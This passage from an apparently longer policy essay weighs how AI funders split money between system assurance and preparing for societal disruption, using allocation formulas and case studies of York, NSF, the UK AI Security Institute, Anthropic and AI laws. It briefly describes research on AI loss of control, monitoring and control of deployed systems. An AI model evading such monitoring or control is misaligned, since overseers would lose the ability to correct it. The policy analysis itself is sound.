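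The figures depend on about 40 inputs, some of which Cook thought about for only five minutes. The model treats AI's abilities and safety research as separate, but AI may do much of the later research. A user can approximate this by raising the returns to late spending. The model also leaves out most research that other people pay for. In a rival model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeded 5%, even if AGI came soon. The two models agree only that an earlier AGI date generally calls for faster spending. Saving is also risky. More than half of the wealth that Cook and Corlouer counted in the movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt the following month.

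### A case with early and late disruption

The institute can add timing to its model. It has 75 million to prepare for disruption and can choose between quick work and patient work. Quick work, such as speeding up unemployment payments, helps whenever disruption comes. Patient work does nothing if disruption comes within five years, but if disruption comes later, it does three times as much good per million as quick work. The institute could do patient work by training specialists, or it could save the money and later buy research from AI systems that do the work better or more cheaply.

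Let p be the chance that disruption comes early and y the amount spent on quick work. With logarithmic returns, the institute maximises

p ln y + (1 − p) ln(y + 3(75 − y)).

The best choice satisfies

p/y = 2(1 − p) ÷ (225 − 2y), so y = 112.5p.

Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. According to Forethought, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has a median forecast of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental tasks, which makes p roughly 50%. These forecasts give a reasonable range for p, although they are about when such AI will arrive, and disruption could come before or after that. The table shows spending on quick work, in millions, for three values of patient work.

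| Chance of early disruption | Patient work worth 1.5 times as much if disruption is late | Worth 3 times as much | Worth 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 | 22.5 | 17 |
| 50% | 75 (everything) | 56 | 42 |

Even if patient work is worth ten times as much, the institute still puts more than 20% of the money into quick work when the chance of early disruption is 20%. With logarithmic returns, the loss from having almost nothing ready is very large, and quick work keeps some value if disruption comes late. If the institute planned only for late disruption, the most likely case, it would do no quick work.

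In this case, timing leaves the split between the two sides at 25 and 75, but it can greatly change how much the institute spends on each this year. If p is 20% and the institute saves the money for patient work, it spends 25 million on assurance now and 22.5 million on disruption. Assurance then receives more than half of this year's spending with only a quarter of the weight, so one year's spending can't be used to judge the institute's priorities. A government institute that must spend its money within the year can start training or long data collection instead of saving.

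The best timing may differ for money and for people. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, extra money will do little good because there will be too little time to train researchers or start organisations. Experienced people who can start at once should therefore give more attention to early scenarios than funders do. Over a longer period, a funder might pay for thousands of AI systems to do research, without having to recruit people. The note also suggests that work against concentrated power and damaged public knowledge does most good if full automation is more than ten years away. The note is rough and relies on its writers' own estimates, but an institute could apply its distinction between money and people by assigning current staff to quick work and putting new money into training.

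### What the formula leaves out

The formula lets spending vary smoothly, but a team may be useless below a certain size. 80,000 Hours notes that returns can increase with size within an organisation even if they diminish across a whole field. Suppose a vehicle-testing site costs 30 million a year to run, and a smaller one could not test anything useful. The institute cannot sensibly spend 25 million on it. In the model, rounding up to 30 million is equivalent to losing only 0.6 million, so the choice is easy. If e were 0.5 and the formula gave assurance 10 million, the institute would have to choose between tripling that amount, sharing a site with another body, and leaving the tests to others.

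The institute can move money between the two areas faster than its staff can change fields. An engineer who can tell whether a radar and a camera will fail together cannot simply start estimating how automation affects tax revenue. If the institute now spends 60 million on assurance, cutting that to 25 million in one year would mean losing engineers before the economists who replaced them had learned the subject. The cut would also be hard to reverse if the estimated weights turned out to be wrong. A gradual change is safer, and the institute loses little by it because moderate errors in the split do little harm.

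Legal duties limit the choice further. If the institute is also a regulator, the law may require it to act on a car that drives past stopped school buses, whatever the expected benefit of working on something else. It should fund that duty first and use the formula to divide the rest of the money. If the duty costs 40 million, the loss in the model is equivalent to about 5 million compared with the best split. That figure may help legislators write the law, but it does not entitle officials to ignore it. The people at risk have a claim to protection that the weights do not include.

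The deepest disagreements about weights are over how to count people who do not exist yet. Most of the case for preparing for job losses does not depend on future people, since the workers are alive now. But some disruption could end in extinction, and someone who counts everyone who might otherwise live in future could easily multiply the weight of disruption by 100. The weights would then be 1 for assurance and 300 for disruption, and assurance would get 0.3 million out of 100 million. 80,000 Hours counts future generations in its rankings and says that comparisons between different kinds of benefit depend heavily on such values.

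Leaving future people out can also favour accepting more risk from AI. Bostrom (2026) considers when to develop superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count, and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because people alive today will die anyway unless something changes. On that view, speeding up adoption could be a benefit of assurance work. A disagreement about future people can therefore change whether this spillover counts as good or bad, as well as the weights.

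### Choosing a method when people disagree

Suppose the institute's advisers hold two views, which the institute thinks are equally likely to be right. On the first, assurance should have three times the weight of disruption, so assurance gets 75% of the budget and disruption gets 25%. On the second, disruption should have nine times the weight of assurance, so assurance gets 10% and disruption gets 90%.

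The institute could average the two views into a single best estimate. If both views have the same total weight, assurance gets the average of 75 and 10, or 42.5 million. But people who hold the second view may say that far more is at stake than the first view allows. If that gives their view 250 times the total weight, assurance gets only 10.3 million, almost exactly what they would give it. A single estimate therefore favours whoever claims the highest stakes, even if the institute gives both views equal credence.

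A fixed split between worldviews avoids this. Each view is allocated 50 million, however much its supporters say is at stake. Supporters of the first spend 37.5 million on assurance and supporters of the second spend 5 million, 42.5 million in total. The institute has to choose the shares on some other basis, such as how many of its advisers hold each view, and it gives up some benefit if one side is right about the stakes.

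Supporters of each view may also adjust their spending to what the other group spends. Those who hold the first view want assurance to get 75 million in total, so they put their whole 50 million into it. That is already more than the other group would choose for assurance, so they put all of their money into disruption, and the total is split evenly. The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) lists the coordination of funders with different beliefs or preferences among its open problems. Within one institute, the two groups could agree on a joint plan and publish it.

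According to the agenda, a small donor may also do best by giving everything to the single most promising project, while governments and foundations usually diversify because returns diminish and they learn from trying new things. Staged funding lets the institute use what it learns. Under both views, assurance should get at least 10 million and disruption at least 25 million. The institute can release those 35 million now and hold the other 65 million until a review. If the evidence by then supports the first view, the 65 million goes to assurance, for a final split of 75 million for assurance and 25 million for disruption. If it supports the second, the 65 million goes to disruption, and the split is 10 and 90.

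| Method | Assurance (million) | Disruption (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimate, equal stakes | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| Single estimate, second view claims 250 times the stakes | 10.3 | 89.7 |
| Fixed split, each view spends as if alone | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| Fixed split, each view responds to the other | 50 | 50 |
| Staged funding | 10 now, up to 75 in total | 25 now, up to 90 in total |

If the review reached the right answer and the delay did no harm, staged funding would be much better than committing everything at once. A split of 42.5 and 57.5 made without the evidence does only as much good as 79 million divided correctly. But those conditions are hard to meet. Disruption might come before the review, with most of the money unspent. Teams that might lose their funding in a year would struggle to hire, and teams already funded would have a stake in the review's outcome. The institute should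 therefore write down in advance what evidence would justify moving the money, such as a widening gap in young people's employment or signs that assured products spread faster than others, and have outsiders judge whether the evidence meets that standard.

A review can settle only factual questions. Better data might show how fast AI is replacing entry-level workers, but not how much people owe to future generations. The institute could handle the disagreement about values by fixing the split between the two priorities, and the disagreement about facts by releasing each priority's funding in stages. Its legal duties and the smallest useful size of each team would set a minimum budget for each priority.

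## How existing programmes have divided their effort

Few funders publish how they divide their effort between assurance and work on disruption, so outsiders usually have to infer their priorities from grants, staff numbers and research agendas. These sources can conflict, as when a topic has its own heading in an agenda but receives almost no money.

### York and the National Science Foundation

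AMLAS and SACE came out of a University of York programme that Lloyd's Register Foundation, an international charity, has supported since 2017. The University of York (2017) announced a £12 million programme on robots and other autonomous systems, and the university's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* (2024) describes the opening of its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. These figures add up to £22 million, but Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* gives the grant as £13.9 million from 2017 to 2028, or about £1.3 million a year. The two partnerships must therefore overlap or include money from elsewhere.

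Besides its guidance, the programme has run 26 demonstrator projects, in which researchers and outside partners worked to assure particular systems at sea, in space and in hospitals. The projects are worth over £5.5 million, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*. York's experts also contributed to a draft British standard for checking AI used in healthcare. This shows that engineers and standards bodies use the programme's work, though nobody has measured how many accidents it has prevented.

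Nearly all of this work is assurance. Some York projects look beyond engineering. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, researchers worked with disabled young people to redesign autonomous systems around their needs, and the university won £700,000 for a legal and moral framework for deciding who is responsible for what such systems do. But these projects concern the people involved with a particular system rather than the effects on a country when thousands of organisations adopt one. In April 2025 the centre also won funding from ARIA, a British government research agency, to study how the most advanced AI models could be used safely in driverless cars.

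The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid universities for similar research. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for $20 million of grants over two years. Applicants had to define safety precisely for their whole system, list their assumptions about its surroundings, and explain how they would test the result. Projects costing more than $800,000 had to include experiments on a real system. NSF refused to fund work that would make a system safer mainly by making it more accurate. This rule helps keep ordinary capability research from passing as safety research.

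The first $10.9 million went to 11 projects listed by NSF. One team would monitor robots and step in when they behaved dangerously. Another would invent rare but realistic situations to make self-driving software fail, then improve the software. "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term", a Harvard project, aims to stop AI systems from straying from their intended behaviour. None of the 11 projects is about jobs, elections or relations between states.

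Open Philanthropy, however, had a long-term motive for supporting the programme. It recommended $5 million, equal to a quarter of the planned total, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. This fits Krakovna's claim that such donors pay only for work that would also apply to advanced systems. The joint funding is also an example of the agreements Stix and Maas recommend, since NSF and a funder worried about future AI could back the same engineering for different reasons.

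NSF has since archived the call for proposals. It had planned awards only for fiscal years 2023 and 2024, so the archiving is not evidence of a political cut.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, but it does not publish how it divides them or its money among areas of research.

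The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* names six areas of risk. Four concern what people could do with AI or what AI could do without proper control: cyberattacks, misuse of science, other crime, and autonomous systems. The other two concern society. "Human influence" covers manipulation and emotional dependence, which the institute studies mostly through experiments with volunteers. "Societal resilience", new in 2025, covers what happens as AI spreads through businesses and public services.

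The institute's staff borrow methods from safety engineering, as one would expect from the argument about spillovers. They use hazard analysis from nuclear power and aviation, including Leveson's STPA, to map the ways people might lose control of an AI system. They then sketch safety cases to find out which new abilities would defeat existing controls, and build tests for those abilities. They also plan to use what they learn about persuasion to analyse cyberattacks that rely on deceiving people.

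The societal resilience team has a harder job because it has no single system to test. It plans to combine data on how people use AI with interviews, case studies and workplace observation. It wants to track dangers including overreliance on AI, markets unsettled by many interacting agents, and economic instability caused by changes in employment. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute published one result, an analysis of 177,000 tools that AI agents use, meant to show what tasks agents perform. This is useful groundwork, but counting tasks does not show whether anyone has been harmed.

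Grants give a better idea of scale. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced up to £200,000 each for 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and services where organisations are introducing AI, such as hospitals and financial markets. The institute's larger Alignment Project offers up to £1 million per project for research on making advanced AI behave as intended. Its first round awarded £27 million to 60 research teams (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*).

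| Grants | Total | Projects | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| York demonstrators | over £5.5 million | 26 | about £210,000 |
| NSF, first awards | $10.9 million | 11 | about $1 million |
| AI Security Institute, systemic safety | at most £4 million | 20 | at most £200,000 |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | 60 | £450,000 |

The Alignment Project's first round was nearly seven times as large as the grants for societal systems, and possibly more. Outside partners supply some of the project's money, so the ratio is only a rough measure of the institute's own preferences. Alignment research mostly belongs with assurance rather than disruption, because its purpose is to make systems behave well, although it is often called "long-term" research.

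### A new name and a new budget

In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on the most serious risks, particularly those to national security, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse. The change narrowed its work on present harms, including its work on bias, which would usually count as near-term. Work on society as a whole was not cut, and the agenda that followed added societal resilience.

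The government's latest spending plans also favour security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, announced another £120 million for the institute to test AI systems and develop technical standards, and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry. The £120 million has no stated period. It would be three times the annual funding for the research on jobs and industry if spread over four years, and twelve times if spent in one.

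The same package included £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million against cyberattacks. Outbreak surveillance and stronger computer networks help a society absorb shocks, so much of this money pays for societal resilience. The British government is spending far more on resilience to sudden attacks than on understanding slow changes such as the decline in entry-level hiring.

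### Anthropic's research on social effects

AI companies can study some social effects more easily than governments can, because they hold records of how customers use their products. Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, which uses conversations with its Claude models to estimate which tasks people give to AI. Brynjolfsson and other outside researchers used it in their study of young workers' employment.

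In March 2026 Anthropic brought its economic research and societal impacts teams together with its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, in a new Anthropic Institute. Economists there can learn early what an upcoming model can do, and the testers can learn how customers use the models. The arrangement does not show how Anthropic divides its money among the three teams. The company also chooses which data to release, and the data cover only its own customers, so a firm that switches to another company's chatbot would look the same as one that has stopped using AI.

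### The Singapore Consensus

International agendas show what researchers from different countries can agree on. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of rival AI companies and officials from several governments, met in Singapore to discuss research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) groups the resulting priorities into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. These areas contain 13 topics.

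| Area | Topics | Mainly about society |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | 7 | 1 (measuring and forecasting social effects) |
| Building trustworthy systems | 3 | 0 |
| Monitoring and control | 3 | 1 (societal resilience) |

By this count, 2 of the 13 topics, or 15%, are mainly about society. Two more are partly about society. System safety includes how AI interacts with economic and political structures, and monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem includes tracking how people use AI. Counting both would raise the share to 4 in 13, or 31%.

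The space given to each topic follows a similar pattern. Song and colleagues call forecasting social effects "one of the most central goals" of risk assessment and suggest methods for it, such as field tests that start small and expand, as drug trials do. But societal resilience gets a single paragraph at the end. That paragraph covers economic, biological and information security, the adaptation of institutions, and the response to accidents and misuse, though each of these could be a research programme in itself.

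The low share is partly deliberate, because Song and colleagues limited themselves to technical research on general-purpose AI and left out policy research. That excluded many of the people who study disruption and most of York's work on purpose-built components, so the agenda is a poor guide to how much effort either area deserves.

Rivalry may be another reason for the emphasis on systems. Song and colleagues looked for research that competitors would gain from sharing, and compared it to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Two rival states can share a method for testing whether a model helps people make weapons, since both are safer if the other uses it. They would find it harder to share a study of how AI could help a government stay in power.

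### What the law requires

According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in 2025 that regulation was part of companies' motive for paying for assurance, which includes product testing. The institute's examples included the European Union's AI Act and a New York City law on automated hiring tools.

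The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has one set of duties for high-risk uses and another for powerful models. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness, managing critical infrastructure, and serving as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its training data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and show before sale that the system complies. An engineer who has followed AMLAS would recognise most of these steps. Cars and aircraft stay mainly under their own safety laws, so the Act has little direct effect on a robotaxi's braking.

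The law places duties on every developer of a general-purpose model, and stricter ones on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Its duties for high-risk uses were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products. Technical standards were late, and companies had complained about the cost. The proposal would postpone the part of the Act closest to traditional product safety while leaving the newer duties for models in place.

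American states have concentrated on the largest developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe three state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which had passed by 4 December.

| Law or proposal | Stage | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
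| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | New regulator that could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | New regulator, whose approval an advanced model would need before release |
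| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | New regulator, government evaluators inside companies, wider liability, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the measures in the table requires anyone to study long-term social effects. California's law shows why such effects tend not to be covered. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A million people could lose their jobs over ten years without any incident for a developer to report. The limits in the SAFE AI Act could give society more time to adapt, but the Act would not require anyone to find out how much time society needs.

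The European law goes a little further, because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole". A voluntary code of practice for showing compliance lists four risks that developers who follow it must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Assessing harmful manipulation could lead a developer to study effects on elections. Falling wages are much less likely to qualify as a systemic risk, because they result from thousands of employers' decisions rather than from any single model.

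A different kind of law could fill part of this gap. In November 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report to the Department of Labor any layoffs caused by AI. Employers may not know or admit why a job disappeared, and the bill would capture dismissals better than it would capture young people who were never hired. Even so, it would create a public record that no safety framework provides.

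For now, the law supports a market for testers and auditors, while research on social effects depends on grants, academic posts and companies' goodwill. When the Illinois audits begin, they will probably draw more skilled people into assurance work on the largest models.

### Separate or joint teams

The British institute and Anthropic each keep their specialist teams within one organisation, which makes it easier for the teams to share methods and data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that most safety and ethics papers do not address the other field, which suggests that contact between specialists seldom happens by itself.

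The drawback is that one set of priorities then governs both kinds of work. The AI Security Institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government body is best placed to reduce. A model that helps hackers attack a power station easily meets all three criteria. A slow decline in graduate hiring may eventually do great harm, but in any given year it would be hard to justify assigning staff to it over other risks. The Treasury announced money for research on jobs separately from the institute's £120 million, which avoids this competition for resources.

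Separate budgets with shared data would therefore be sensible. A labour economist could use the institute's information about new models without having to show that unemployment is a security threat. The evidence for this arrangement is thin, because nobody has compared the results of joint and separate teams with similar budgets.

### Which work is cut when politics changes

Political change has not consistently favoured either system safety or societal preparation. The British institute dropped bias from its remit when it was renamed, but new research on society followed. In June 2025 the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also dropping the word "safety", but kept an interest in testing. In Europe, the Commission's proposed delay would affect product-style assurance.

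In these cases, governments have most readily dropped work they associate with political disputes or costs to business, and most readily protected work they can describe as national security. Both groups include near-term and long-term work. The Ada Lovelace Institute expected the turn against regulation to weaken assurance too, since companies that no longer have to comply with a rule have one less reason to pay for testing. Its researchers asked practitioners how customers and markets could motivate testing instead. Customers may pay to know that a hospital tool is safe, but few have a commercial reason to fund studies of how AI affects tax revenue or elections, so research on disruption would be harder to sustain this way.

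Money from outside government gives research some protection from political change. The York grant runs until 2028 whoever wins the next election, so researchers can spend years developing a method and then try it on real systems. But a charity can also change its priorities, and £1.3 million a year is too little to replace a national institute.
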